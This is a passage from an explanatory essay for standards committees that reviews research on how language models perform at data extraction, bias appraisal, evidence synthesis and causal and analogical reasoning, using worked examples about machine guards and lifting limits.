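Scoring explains part of the gap between background and outcomes. A background item passed if about 80% of its content was right, but an outcome item passed only if its numbers had no errors. The stricter rule is the relevant one for a committee because a review needs exact numbers. The paper appeared in April 2026, but the researchers began the extractions in May 2024, and all three models are now obsolete.

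Very few of the errors were fabrications. In the first run, ChatGPT-4o made 77 errors on outcomes: 62 missing values, 11 incorrect values, 2 invented values and 2 errors that fitted none of these categories. Gemini's poor score came almost entirely from 136 values that it failed to extract. Asking Gemini to find problems in its answer and improve it raised its average from 27.8% to 63%. Neither this prompt nor an instruction to think step by step made much difference to the other two models.

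Incorrect values are more dangerous than missing ones, which a reviewer can notice and fill in. Some of the incorrect values were real numbers from the right paper but for the wrong group of patients or the wrong point in time, which makes them harder to notice.

The Japanese guideline drew on clinical research, which tends to report its results in a regular form, but evidence on workplaces or public health is more varied. Simmons, Evans and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Feasibility and Acceptability of a Bespoke Large Language Model Pipeline*, tested a system that the UK Health Security Agency had built around Llama 3-70B, a 2024 model from Meta. The system retrieves passages from each article. The researchers compared 173 items it extracted from 24 studies with those extracted by people. The studies came from an earlier review of measures against COVID-19 and included trials, surveys,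 interviews and computer models.

Only 42% of the items were accurate. Another 28% had minor errors, 21% had major ones, and two items (1.2%) were hallucinations. The reviewers also applied a looser test and judged that they would have accepted 68% of the items from a human colleague. On this test, 92% of the model's descriptions of a study's objective and setting were acceptable, but only 50% of its 24 descriptions of outcomes were acceptable, and only one was completely accurate.

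The instructions may have caused some of these failures. The reviewers wanted the dates of the study period, but the model was asked for the duration and given "10 weeks" as an example. They wanted the outcomes relevant to the review, but the model was asked which outcomes the study monitored. A person new to the review would probably have made some of the same mistakes with the same instructions.

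Simmons and colleagues also repeated 116 of the extractions ten times, with the setting for randomness close to zero. On average, about seven of the ten answers were identical. Some of the variation was only in wording, but a second reviewer who repeats an extraction may still not get the text that the first reviewer checked.

Language models are much more accurate at extracting stated facts than at making judgements. Mahmoudi, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Assessment of Large Language Models' (ChatGPT) Performance in Data Extraction*, asked GPT-4 for 60 items from ten papers that modelled the spread of COVID-19. With the final prompts, it was right on 28 of the 30 items that the papers stated outright, such as the country, and on 15 of the 30 that required it to classify how each paper treated human behaviour, such as whether the epidemic model included people's compliance with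 the rules.

### When 2% of the values are wrong

A review that extracts 20 items from each of 40 studies has 800 values in its table. If 2% were wrong, the table would have 16 errors, and whether they mattered would depend on which values were wrong. The lowest error rate in Clark and colleagues' review was 4%, and the median was 14%, which would mean 112 errors in this table.

To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that all 40 studies of hand speed have equal weight and report the same figures as in the guard example. These are an average of 1.2 metres per second and the 1.8 metres per second that the committee needs, which gives a distance of 450 mm.

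If all 16 errors are in the columns for country and year of publication, the distance is still 450 mm. If one of them is an average speed in the wrong column, the pooled speed falls to 1.785 and the distance to 446 mm, which is hardly worth worrying about. If all 16 are of this kind, the pooled speed is

(24 × 1.8 + 16 × 1.2) / 40 = 1.56 metres per second

and the distance is 390 mm. But a single error can do more damage than that. If one very large study carries half of the total weight and its speed is the wrong one, the pooled speed is 1.5 and the distance 375 mm.

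A misplaced decimal point can also give a study such a weight. If it makes the standard error ten times too small, the weight becomes a hundred times too large, because the weight is 1 divided by the square of the standard error. The study would then account for 72% of the total weight. If it had measured older workers and found a speed of 1.5 metres per second, the calculated distance would be 396 mm, even though every speed in the table was correct.

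The errors are unlikely to be spread evenly across the columns. Oami et al. and Simmons et al. both found more errors in the outcomes, which are the values that go into the formula.

### Appraisal of bias

Clark and colleagues found only three studies of appraisal, whose results varied widely. On 30 randomised trials, ChatGPT's judgements differed from the human reviewers' 15% of the time and Claude's differed 10% of the time. GPT-4's differed 56% of the time on 307 non-randomised studies and 40% of the time on 797 case reports and case series.

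A likely reason is that researchers often state directly in a trial report how they assigned people to groups, and the model can look for that passage. To assess an observational study, the reviewer has to think of other possible causes of the result and judge whether the researchers dealt with them, which may require knowledge that isn't in the paper. Committees that write workplace standards rely mostly on observational studies. If a model wrongly judges these studies to be free of bias, the committee may rate the evidence as more certain than it is.

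### Whether models reach the reviewers' conclusions

In the studies so far, the model did one part of the review. In *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model given the right studies reaches the same conclusion as the experts. Their test, MedEvidence, leaves out searching and screening, so any errors must come from reading the studies or putting them together.

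The test draws on 100 reviews published between 2014 and April 2024 by Cochrane, an international non-profit known for careful reviews of health care. Each review included 12 or fewer studies, all with at least an abstract in the PubMed database. Three people with graduate training turned statements in the reviews' results into questions. For instance, one review found that two doses of a cholera vaccine reduced cases over two years. The question is whether the risk of cholera at two years with the vaccine is higher than, lower than or the same as with a placebo, and the correct answer is "lower".

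The five possible answers are "higher", "lower", "no difference", "insufficient data" and "uncertain effect". "Insufficient data" means that the reviewers had no studies they could analyse, and "uncertain effect" means that they did an analysis but could not draw a conclusion from it. To make sure that each question was answerable, the team checked that studies carrying at least 75% of the weight in the review's analysis reported usable numbers. The test has 284 questions and draws on 329 articles. The models received the full text of 114 articles and the abstracts of the rest.

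Polzak and colleagues tested 24 models in the first version of the study and 25 in the version published in 2026 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Each model explained its reasoning before choosing an answer. DeepSeek V3 matched the reviewers most often, on 62.4% of the questions, followed by GPT-4.1 on 60.4%. In a separate check without the articles, DeepSeek V3 scored only 32.4%, which suggests that it was using the articles and had not simply memorised the reviews.

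Performance improved substantially as model size increased from 7 billion to 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), but only slightly beyond that. Reasoning models had no consistent advantage. DeepSeek V3 beat its reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek R1, but a version of Llama 3.3 trained on R1's output beat the ordinary Llama 3.3. Extra training on medical texts didn't help and usually made results worse. Some medical models' low scores were partly due to formatting, because answers that weren't in the required form were marked wrong.

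The models agreed with the Cochrane reviewers much more often when the source studies were stronger and the reviewers were more certain of the evidence. They did worst on questions where the right answer was "uncertain effect", which they tended not to choose. The better models often confused it with "no difference". This is a serious mistake for anyone writing a requirement, because a committee would read an unknown effect as a finding that the evidence favours neither option.

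One of these questions concerned a trial in English schools that compared daily testing with ten days of isolation for pupils who had been near a COVID-19 case. All 24 models got it wrong. DeepSeek V3 correctly reported a ratio of infection rates of 0.96, with a plausible range from 0.75 to 1.22, and answered "no difference". But this range is compatible with anything from a quarter fewer infections to about a fifth more. The Cochrane reviewers had called the effect uncertain because of this wide range and because much of the test data for staff was missing. The model's figure also covered only infections with symptoms, although the question was about all infections.

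Another question was whether methylphenidate, a stimulant, reduces fatigue in people with Parkinson's disease. In the only source, fatigue fell significantly in the drug group but not significantly in the placebo group. DeepSeek V3 answered that the drug worked. The Cochrane reviewers compared the two groups directly and found no difference. The placebo group had also improved, though by less, and an improvement can be significant in one group and just short of significant in the other even when the groups differ very little. Every fact in DeepSeek V3's answer was in the abstract, and again none of the models gave the right answer.

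Polzak and colleagues conclude that models lack scientific scepticism. To support this, they made a second comparison, counting how many of a question's sources, read alone, pointed to the review's conclusion. DeepSeek V3 was right 92% of the time when all of them did and 41% of the time when none did. But they used DeepSeek V3 itself to read the individual sources, which weakens the comparison, because a model that understands every source on a question correctly will tend to get the whole question right. The team later had two clinicians do the same reading, and they agreed with the model 74% of the time. The result for certainty of evidence does not have this problem, because the ratings came from the Cochrane reviewers.

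The team also told the models to summarise each study's design and grade its strength before answering. Weak evidence was still linked to wrong answers. Five of the weakest models improved, but DeepSeek V3's accuracy dropped by nearly 20%.

For the 2026 version, the researchers gave three clinicians who had not worked on the project 20 questions each, with the same material as the models. The clinicians took about ten minutes per question and matched the Cochrane reviewers on 72%. With only 60 answers, that figure has a margin of error of roughly 11 points either way, so the clinicians may have been no better than the best model, which scored 62%. The Cochrane reviewers had much more time and could read papers in full where the test supplied only an abstract. MedEvidence therefore shows that a quick reading by a model can't replace a systematic review, but a quick reading by an expert may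 not be able to either.

All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and better ones have come out since. More recent work suggests that synthesis is still hard. *Knowledge Synthesis Review Framework* (Shafqat, Patterson and Liss, 2026) compared systems on screening, extraction, analysis and synthesis, using a mix of academic studies, industry reports, policy documents and media articles. That mix is closer to what a technical committee reads than a set of clinical trials would be. Performance fell most in interpretive analysis and in synthesis across sources.

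### Answers and syntheses in words

Systematic reviews for the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality often include "contextual questions" about background, such as what happens to people with a compressed spinal cord if they aren't treated. Reviewers don't answer these questions by pooling numbers. In *Using Large Language Models to Address Contextual Questions in Systematic Reviews*, Hempel, Sysawang and colleagues (2026) took one contextual question from each of 25 reviews, five of them still unpublished, and put it to ChatGPT, Bard, Claude 2 or Perplexity. Two experts compared the answers with those in the reviews.

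They rated the structure of the answers at 4.48 out of 5 on average and found few factual errors, but they rated agreement with the reviewers' answers at 2.86 on average. On telehealth for women's preventive care, for example, the model's answer scored 4.5 for structure and contained no errors but got the lowest possible score for agreement. The answers tended to be general introductions to the subject that didn't address the question, and rarely expressed uncertainty.

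A low score did not always mean a bad answer, because some low-scoring answers contained valid points that the reviewers had left out. Only Perplexity gave references, and one of its answers cited three works that a research librarian could not find. Checking an answer took 10 to 60 minutes. The model versions are no longer available, so nobody can repeat the study exactly.

When studies consist of interviews or descriptions, reviewers may use qualitative synthesis, a set procedure for combining findings in words. In thematic synthesis, for example, they label passages in each study, group the labels into themes and work out what the themes have in common. Pizard, Moreira and colleagues (2025), in *On the Use of Large Language Models for Qualitative Synthesis*, tried this twice with language models and compared the results with unpublished syntheses done by hand.

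In the first trial, ChatGPT-4o carried out a thematic synthesis of two papers. Its themes were relevant but superficial, and its intermediate steps weren't always based on the text. When the researchers told it to act as a group of experts reaching a consensus, it distorted several of the papers' arguments. The second trial used newer models, ChatGPT 5 Thinking and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 12 studies. They summarised the papers very well and were good at sorting them into categories, but were much worse at identifying the limitations each study had found. At first they listed points that a paper only mentioned, sometimes from its discussion of other people's work. Even after the researchers told them to use only results, they didn't always do so.

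Pizard and colleagues often doubted that the models were following the method at all. A model can produce a list of themes that looks like a thematic synthesis without having gone through the steps, and when asked afterwards how it worked, it tends to describe the method in general terms. Requesting each step separately and checking the result before going on made the output more consistent. These were two small trials by a single team, based largely on the researchers' own observations. They repeatedly found the output useful at first glance and changed their minds on a closer reading. They think checking a model's synthesis may take as much work as doing one by hand.

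### How often people make the same errors

Clark and colleagues' table of results includes one direct comparison between a model and non-experts, from a test by Issaiy and colleagues. The non-experts screened 1,198 records, of which experts had judged 148 relevant. They rejected 56 of the relevant records (38%), while ChatGPT rejected 8 (5%). But ChatGPT wrongly kept 366 irrelevant records, compared with 19 for the non-experts. In this test, ChatGPT was a better choice than an untrained assistant if the main concern is missed studies.

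People also make mistakes in data extraction. In Mahmoudi and colleagues' study, two trained researchers extracted the 60 items independently before comparing answers. They disagreed on 6 of the 30 stated facts and 11 of the 30 judgements. At least one entry in each contradictory pair must be wrong, so at least 10% of the individual entries on stated facts were errors, and at least 18% of those on judgements. By the fourth version of the prompts, GPT-4 was more accurate than the average researcher on the stated facts, but it remained less accurate on the judgements. Its output also revealed four errors in the answers the researchers had agreed on.

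Oami and colleagues also had to correct mistakes in the guideline members' data. Their two checkers didn't always agree on whether a model had made an error. For outcomes, they agreed on 76% of ChatGPT-4o's items and 87% of Gemini's. Even Clark and colleagues, who did their review without AI and screened every record in pairs, made mistakes in reporting it. Besides swapping labels in the abstract, they write in the text that they excluded 2,971 of 3,071 records and had 131 left, which doesn't add up. Their flow diagram shows that the number excluded must have been 2,940.

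The samples are too small and the tasks too different to give a reliable human error rate, but human error still matters to the comparison. Most of the studies compare one model working alone with two people who have discussed their disagreements, and one person working alone would also do worse than that pair. A committee should compare a model with whoever would otherwise do the job. Many technical committees don't carry out systematic reviews, so for them that would be a busy expert reading a few papers.

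### How researchers report their results

Models have had low error rates in some studies of data extraction. In two of the extraction studies that Clark and colleagues cover, Claude 2 got 4% of about 160 items wrong. In another, ChatGPT-4o got 8% of 484 items wrong, and the paper's title says it could serve as the second person in data extraction.

In *Large language models for systematic reviews were reported to perform well* (June 2026), Lai, Sousa-Pinto and colleagues examined 229 studies that tested language models on 440 review tasks. The researchers who ran these studies claimed that the model was better than what they compared it with for 65% of the tasks, and that it was ready for practical use for 48%, though nearly always with qualifications. Their reports often left out information that readers would need to check these claims. On a scale from 0 to 1, the reports scored an average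 of 0.30 for details of the model and 0.12 for information about a protocol, the plan that researchers write before they begin.

The most important omission concerns how researchers develop their prompts. If they try several prompts on a set of papers and report the best one's score on those same papers, the score will be too high because they have fitted the prompt to those papers. They can avoid this by setting some papers aside until the prompt is final. Lai and colleagues found no report of this precaution in 439 of 440 tasks (99.8%). Some researchers may have taken it without saying so, but Clark and colleagues noticed the same weakness in their 19 studies. Mahmoudi and colleagues acknowledge the risk in their own work. GPT-4's score rose from 43% to 72% over seven versions of their prompts, but they measured both figures on the same ten papers, so the prompts might well do worse on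 other papers.

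## Causal questions: does the evidence show that one thing produces another

A claim is causal if it means that changing one thing would change another, as in "fitting a guard prevents injuries". An association is only a tendency of two things to occur together. For example, machines with guards could have fewer injuries even if the guards did nothing.

A standards committee needs causal evidence because a requirement changes the machines. If the standard reads "the machine shall have a guard", manufacturers will add guards to machines that would otherwise have had none, and the committee needs evidence that adding them reduces injuries. An association is enough for some other purposes, such as predicting which machines will lead to insurance claims next year.

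Guards and injuries can be associated for other reasons. In confounding, a third factor affects both. For example, dangerous plants may fit more guards and also have more injuries. In reverse causation, the supposed effect comes first, as when a plant fits a guard because someone has been hurt. Like the cross-sectional studies behind the OCRA method, a survey of guards and past injuries can't show which came first. In selection bias, the way machines or people entered the study distorts the result. If unguarded machines cause the worst injuries and the victims leave their jobs, a survey of current operators will miss them, and unguarded machines will look safer than they are.

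Deciding at random which machines get a guard would avoid most of this, but employers have usually made that decision already.

### How a useful guard can look harmful

Suppose researchers follow 2,000 cutting machines for a year, half of them with guards, and count the machines on which somebody was injured.

| | With guard | Without guard |
|---|---|---|
| High-hazard plants | 90 of 900 (10%) | 20 of 100 (20%) |
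| Low-hazard plants | 1 of 100 (1%) | 18 of 900 (2%) |
| All plants | 91 of 1,000 (9.1%) | 38 of 1,000 (3.8%) |

Guards halve the risk of injury in both high-hazard and low-hazard plants. Overall, however, guarded machines have more than twice the injury rate of unguarded ones, because 90% of guarded machines are in high-hazard plants, compared with only 10% of unguarded ones. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

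To remove the effect of the plants, the researchers can calculate both rates for the same mix of plants:

adjusted rate = Σ (injury rate in plants of type h × share of all machines in plants of type h)

Each type of plant has 1,000 of the 2,000 machines, so both weights are 0.5. The adjusted rate is 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 1% = 5.5% with guards and 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 2% = 11% without them.

The committee can read these as the rates to expect with guards on every machine and with guards on none, but only if plant type is the sole confounder. If managers in the high-hazard plants fitted guards to their oldest machines first, comparing the 10% with the 20% also means comparing machines of different ages.

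Adjusting for more factors isn't always better. Suppose guards prevent injuries partly by slowing operators down. If the researchers compared only machines that run at the same speed, they would remove part of the benefit they were trying to measure. The table can't show whether a factor is a confounder or a step between the guard and the injury, so someone has to know how the plants work.

### A correct citation for a wrong conclusion

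A model summarising this study might write, "Injuries were more common on guarded machines (9.1%) than on unguarded machines (3.8%), which suggests that guards increase risk." The study exists and contains both figures, and a second person extracting them independently would get the same numbers. But the conclusion is wrong because it rests on an unsupported inference. To find this error, a reviewer has to check the injury rates for each type of plant and ask who decided which machines got guards.

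A more cautious summary could be just as harmful. "Guards were associated with more injuries" is true, but a committee that read only this sentence might well drop the requirement for guards.

Summaries often leave out the details that would prevent such a mistake. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. The models strongly tended to state conclusions more broadly than the research warranted, and newer models tended to do worse than older ones. The models included ChatGPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which newer versions have since replaced. The study examined how broadly conclusions were stated, not whether they were causal, but a short summary tends to lose details like the breakdown by type of plant.

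The causal wording can also come from the source. *Causal Language in Observational Studies* (2025) describes a program trained on 3,061 sentences to recognise words like "increase" and "lead to" as causal and "associated with" as correlational. The program found at least one causal sentence in 31.0% of 81,132 conclusions. It will have misread some sentences, and some of the causal claims may be justified, since a well-designed observational study can support a causal conclusion. But if a paper on the guards concluded that "guards increased injuries", a model could repeat this faithfully and pass any check that compares its summary with the source.

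*Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) reports that older models used to detect exaggeration made the most errors when one document contained a direct causal claim and the other a weaker one, as with "guards reduce injuries" and "guards may reduce injuries". The models did best when both statements were about correlations.

### What models can learn about causes from text

*A Survey on Enhancing Causal Reasoning Ability of Large Language Models* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2025) says that models struggle with causal reasoning because learning to predict text captures the correlations in it but doesn't by itself separate correlation from causation. It adds that models often reproduce reasoning from their training text, including its mistakes about causes.

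This explanation is incomplete, because a model learns correlations between words rather than between guards and injuries, and some of those words were written by people who had done experiments. A model trained on many statements that guards prevent injuries can repeat a correct causal claim without being able to work it out from data, as Floridi and colleagues accept. It might even flag the totals in the guard study as implausible and check for a confounder. Such training wouldn't help with a hazard that nobody has written about, and it can mislead when the usual cause isn't the actual one.

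An informal test of the second problem used a patient whose cough began before the first dose of enalapril, a blood-pressure drug known for causing coughs. HLTH (2026), a health-technology network, reports that a Dr Farag gave the case to 13 models in March 2026, including ChatGPT-5.2, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini consistently answered correctly because it checked the timeline early, according to *Clinical AI cough test exposes timeline reasoning failures*, a trade press article. Grok could answer correctly when one of the agents in its debate checked the order of events. Other answers sounded plausible but missed that the drug could not have started a cough the patient already had. One case is not enough to rank the models, but a model could make the same error when a committee uses it to review a study of plants that fitted guards after accidents.

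Reviewers may also ask a model what could strengthen or weaken a causal conclusion. In 2024, researchers tested how consistently 21 models did this, and Cui, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Nuance Matters*, report the results. Each model received a cause and an effect, such as closer global economic integration and wider income gaps. It built up a list of five factors that would support the link and five that would count against it, in order of strength. Later, the same model had to rank its own ten factors again. The researchers compared the two orders with Kendall's tau:

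τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in reversed order) / all pairs

A tau of 1 means the two orders are identical, and 0 is what chance would give. GPT-4o ranked a supporting factor above an opposing one in 96% of pairs, but its tau was only 0.32 within the supporting factors and 0.23 within the opposing ones. A tau of 0.23 means about 61% of pairs were in the same order in both rankings, compared with 50% by chance. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest tau in both groups, at 0.61 and 0.44.

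These models are now outdated, and a consistent ranking could still be wrong. The results do suggest using such a list to find possible confounders, but not relying on its order to decide which to investigate.

### How researchers test causal reasoning

Researchers build some causal tests from problems with known answers. One example is CLadder, a 2023 test by Zhijing Jin and colleagues. *Evaluation of Causal Reasoning for Large Language Models in Contextualized Clinical Scenarios* (2025) describes its 10,000 questions as formal causal problems translated into ordinary language. The questions follow the computer scientist Judea Pearl's "ladder of causation", which goes from associations to interventions (changing something) and then to counterfactuals (what would have happened otherwise).

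Corr2Cause, from the same period, tests whether models can tell which causal conclusions follow from a set of correlations. For example, a question might describe worn blades and tired operators as each correlated with accidents but not with each other. If no other factors are involved, both must be causes of accidents, because any other arrangement would make worn blades and tiredness correlated. If worn blades caused accidents and accidents made operators tired, for instance, worn blades would be correlated with tired operators.

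These tests give a model the facts and measure only whether it draws the right causal conclusion, so a missing document or outdated knowledge can't explain a wrong answer. But supplying the facts also makes the questions easier than a review in one respect. A CLadder-style question about the guards would include the rates for each type of plant, whereas a real paper might report only the totals, and the reviewer would have to realize unprompted that plant type might matter. Developers can also train models on similar questions. Scores from 2023 are therefore weak evidence of how a current model would handle a review.

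*Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (2025) uses academic texts instead, which differ in length, in subject and in how explicitly they state causal links. The best model had an average F1 score of 0.535. F1 combines the share of the correct links that a model finds with the share of its answers that are correct:

F1 = 2 × correct links found / (links the model listed + links it should have listed)

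A model that found 11 of the 20 causal links in a paper and added 10 wrong ones would score about 0.54. This is a poor result, even though the task covers only part of what a committee needs. A model could find every causal link in a text without noticing that the research behind it was confounded.

Other recent tests come closer to that problem. *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning* (2025) tests models on statistical pitfalls in causal inference. Its title refers to a textbook confounder, hot weather, which increases both ice cream sales and swimming. InterveneBench tests models on designing causal studies in real social systems. *CausalDS* (2026) and *ACED-Bench* (2026) test agents, which are models that work through a task in several steps. *CausalDS* covers data analysis, and *ACED-Bench* covers how agents gather causal evidence and act on it.

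A committee can also run its own small test. It could give a product a paper like the guard study, with totals in the abstract and rates by plant in a table near the end, and ask whether the standard should require guards. Changing the numbers and the type of machine would help show whether the model had used the table or only repeated from its training data that guards are usually good.

### Causal errors in medical answers

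In *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025) estimated how many errors come from causal and temporal reasoning. They tested 11 models on seven tasks. Three tasks required a model to judge a randomly suggested answer to a medical question, recognise that none of the listed answers was right, or spot a nonsensical question. The other four tested memory, for example by asking for an article's title given its number in the PubMed database.

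A correct answer earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 0.25. A guess with more than a 20% chance of being right still gains points on average, so this scoring only partly removes the incentive to guess, which Kalai and colleagues criticised.

In one condition, the researchers added "Let's think step by step" to each question. Recent models, which already did well, improved moderately but consistently. Online search noticeably helped Gemini 2.0 Thinking but made less difference to DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. Physicians who audited the remaining hallucinations traced 64–72% of them to failures of causal or temporal reasoning.

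Mistakes about what caused something or when it happened made up 64% to 72% of the errors, not of all answers. If a model made 100 errors in 10,000 answers, 64 to 72 of those errors would be of this kind. Because the figure combines both kinds of mistake, it can't show how common causal errors are on their own.

An earlier version of the study shows how hard it is to separate the two. Seven annotators with medical degrees or equivalent expertise examined five models' output on 20 published hospital cases. In one case, GPT-4o had to put a patient's history in order. The patient had weak legs, bruises and teeth that had fallen out. One annotator objected that the model had left out a gastric bypass from six years earlier that was crucial to the diagnosis. Another noted two missing doctor's visits, and a third noted findings placed at the wrong times. Leaving out the operation made the timeline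 incomplete, but it may also have left out the cause of the symptoms, because a gastric bypass can lead to nutritional deficiencies.

The annotators often disagreed about how to classify errors. Their agreement was 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means identical labels. Kim and colleagues call this moderate, but it is low for a result that depends on sorting errors into types. If the audit behind the 64–72% range involved similar judgements, the range is less precise than it looks.

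In the earlier version, the five models' hallucination rates ranged from 0% to 22% for diagnosis (inferring a cause from its effects), slightly lower than the 0.25% to 24.6% for putting events in order. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 had no hallucinations in their diagnoses. However, the cases were published between 2000 and 2018, so some models may have seen the diagnoses in training.

*AnesSuite* (2025), which tests reasoning about anaesthesia, used different categories and got a different result. It had a language model check each sentence of other models' reasoning for four kinds of flaw. Conclusions that didn't follow and claims that went too far were more common than confusions of cause and effect. The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because "Guards increase risk" could count as a causal failure under the first study's categories and as a conclusion that doesn't follow under those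 of *AnesSuite*.

Researchers also disagree about whether step-by-step reasoning helps. *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (2025) argues that it does not help with clinical text. The paper counts unsupported causal and temporal inferences as hallucinations, along with invented doses, so its hallucination score can't show which of these the extra reasoning affects. The disagreement may also come from the difference between interpreting a patient's record and answering a short medical question. A machine safety committee still has reason to ask a model for its steps, because a reviewer can then see where it went from "guarded machines had more injuries" to "guards increase risk". But the committee can't assume that the size of the gain or the 64–72% range will hold for its own evidence.

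### Tying each causal link to a source

Some researchers have tried to prevent unsupported causal claims by making a model find a source for each one. Ngo and Rahgozar (2026), in *Causal-Enhanced AI Agents for Medical Research Screening*, describe CausalAgent, a system that uses OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. It searches a collection of research abstracts, analyses what it finds and draws a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. Its instructions allow only arrows that the retrieved research supports, and it must cite sources and state the limits of the evidence.

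For a question about how aerobic exercise improves memory in people with Alzheimer's disease, one path in the diagram goes from exercise to fitness to blood flow in the brain to memory. Another goes through BDNF, a protein that supports nerve cells, and the size of the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory.

Ngo and Rahgozar tested the system on 234 abstracts about exercise and dementia. They asked ten questions, once each, and people scored the answers out of 10.

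| System | Total score out of 100 | Answers with a major hallucination | Typical length in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini without the abstracts | 34 | 1 of 10 | 250–400 |
| LightRAG (retrieval without the causal instructions) | 94 | 0 of 10 | 600–900 |
| CausalAgent | 95 | 0 of 10 | 1,600–1,800 |

Most of the gap between 34 and 95 that the researchers emphasise comes from access to the abstracts. One question was about the sample size in "the 36-week study", which a model can't identify without seeing the studies. The fairer comparison is with LightRAG, which retrieves from the same collection. It scored one point less, also had no hallucinations and gave answers less than half as long. With ten questions, a one-point difference could easily be chance.

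The questions also barely tested causal reasoning. Three were about single facts, such as how many weeks an exercise programme lasted, and others were about which studies used a particular memory test or how long the programmes were. The closest to a causal question was about the best duration of exercise for improving cognition. The scores covered accuracy, retrieval, citations, hallucinations and the form of the answer, but not whether the arrows in the diagrams were right. Ngo and Rahgozar planned to find out whether clinicians trusted the diagrams more than ordinary summaries, but report no clinicians' ratings. They acknowledge that ten questions on one subject are too few and suggest 200 for future work.

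A system could get a perfect score for citations and still draw arrows that the evidence doesn't justify. If a paper on the guard study concluded that guards increase injuries, the system could draw an arrow from guards to injuries and cite the paper correctly, even though the paper's data don't support that conclusion.

Limiting the collection to good studies helps, and Ngo and Rahgozar searched for randomised trials and other rigorous designs. But randomisation justifies only some of the causal arrows. A trial that randomly assigns people to exercise can show that exercise raises BDNF and improves memory. Because the trial does not randomise BDNF levels, the arrow from BDNF to memory could still be confounded, for instance if healthier participants have both more of the protein and better memories.

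Joining arrows from different studies in a causal diagram can also produce a path that holds for nobody. Suppose one study shows that guards slow down experienced operators, and another shows that a slower pace prevents injuries among new operators. A diagram could connect these findings into a path from guards through slower work to fewer injuries. But if guards don't slow new operators and a slower pace doesn't protect experienced ones, nobody benefits through this path, even though both arrows have a source and both studies are sound.

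To judge an arrow, the committee needs to know how the researchers chose the machines, who decided which ones got guards, whether the guards came before the injuries, and which confounders the analysis accounted for. CausalAgent used only abstracts, which rarely have room for all of this.

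## Analogical questions: can a finding be carried from one case to another

Even a sound causal finding comes from particular people, machines or substances, and a standard usually has to cover others. To apply the finding to them, a committee reasons by analogy. It maps the relations in a known case onto a new one and concludes that what held in the first will hold in the second. Whether the analogy is sound depends on whether the relevant relations match, however similar or different the two cases look.

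A committee setting an exposure limit for an untested chemical may estimate its toxicity from data on a similar one, a method toxicologists call read-across. Methanol and ethanol are both clear, flammable alcohols whose molecules differ by one carbon atom and two hydrogen atoms. But the body turns methanol into formic acid, which can cause blindness, and ethanol into acetic acid, the acid in vinegar. A committee that estimated methanol's toxicity from ethanol's because the molecules are similar would badly underestimate the danger. It needs to know what the body turns each substance into and which organs those products harm.

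Clinical guidelines depend on analogies too, such as when a panel applies a trial of 50-year-olds with one disease to 80-year-olds with several. In GRADE, reviewers can lower the certainty of the evidence for such indirectness, but they shouldn't do so for every difference. A drug trial from another country may still apply if patients there have the same disease and respond to the drug in the same way. Reviewers have to judge whether a difference would change the result, which requires knowing how the treatment works.

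### A lifting limit based on young men

Suppose a committee wants to limit the weight of boxes that warehouse workers lift once a minute throughout a shift. It has one good experiment, in which men aged 19 to 25 adjusted the weight of a box until they were willing to lift it at that pace for eight hours. (The experiment and its numbers are invented.) They chose 32 kg on average, with a standard deviation, a measure of how much people differ, of 5.5 kg. If the weights follow a bell curve, 90% of the men accept at least

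limit = average − 1.28 × standard deviation = 32 − 1.28 × 5.5 ≈ 25 kg

The standard will apply to men and women of all working ages, and the limit carries over to them only if several things are true.

| What has to hold | What the committee knows |
|---|---|
| The job involves the same kind of lift, at the same height and pace | Known: the paper describes the lifts, and someone can watch the job |
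| Women and older men accept about the same weights as young men | Unknown from this experiment, and doubtful because average strength differs by sex and age |
| A weight that people accept is also one that does not injure them | Unknown: the experiment recorded choices, not injuries |
| A weight that is acceptable for a day stays acceptable for years | Unknown: nobody followed the men afterwards |

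Now suppose somebody measures the other groups. Women accept 22 kg on average, with a standard deviation of 4 kg, and older men accept 29 kg, with a standard deviation of 5.5 kg. At 25 kg, the limit suits about 23% of the women and 77% of the older men. In a workforce that is 40% young men, 20% older men and 40% women, it suits

0.4 × 90% + 0.2 × 77% + 0.4 × 23% ≈ 61%

of the workers, when the committee was aiming for 90%.

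A language model might summarise the original experiment as "Research shows that workers can safely lift 25 kg once a minute throughout a shift." The study exists and the weight is right, but the summary has replaced "men aged 19 to 25" with "workers" and "were willing to lift" with "can safely lift". Peters and Chin-Yee found this kind of broadening in many of the summaries they tested. It is particularly harmful here because a reviewer who sees only the summary, without the original wording, has no reason to lower the grade for indirectness.

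### The dispute over GPT-3 and GPT-4

Psychologists have studied analogies for decades, mostly with puzzles, and researchers have given the same kinds of puzzles to language models. *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Webb, Holyoak and Lu, 2022) compared GPT-3, then OpenAI's main model, with students at the University of California, Los Angeles. One task asked what ijkl changes to if abcd changes to abce. Most people answer ijkm, moving the last letter one step along the alphabet. Another task used a grid of digits with one cell missing. The researchers designed this task themselves so that the model could not have seen it in training. GPT-3 did better than the average student on both.

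GPT-3 did worse on analogies between stories. In one problem, a mule thinks some pears look rotten, wants to get some to find out if he is right, can't reach them and is disappointed. The solver has to choose which of two stories about a girl in a record shop is analogous. In one, she suspects that some records are bad, wants to buy them to check, can't afford them and is disappointed. In the other, she wants the records, can't afford them, and then decides that they are probably boring. Only the first has the same causes and effects as the mule's story. Students clearly beat GPT-3 on such problems, although GPT-4 did better than GPT-3 in a first trial.

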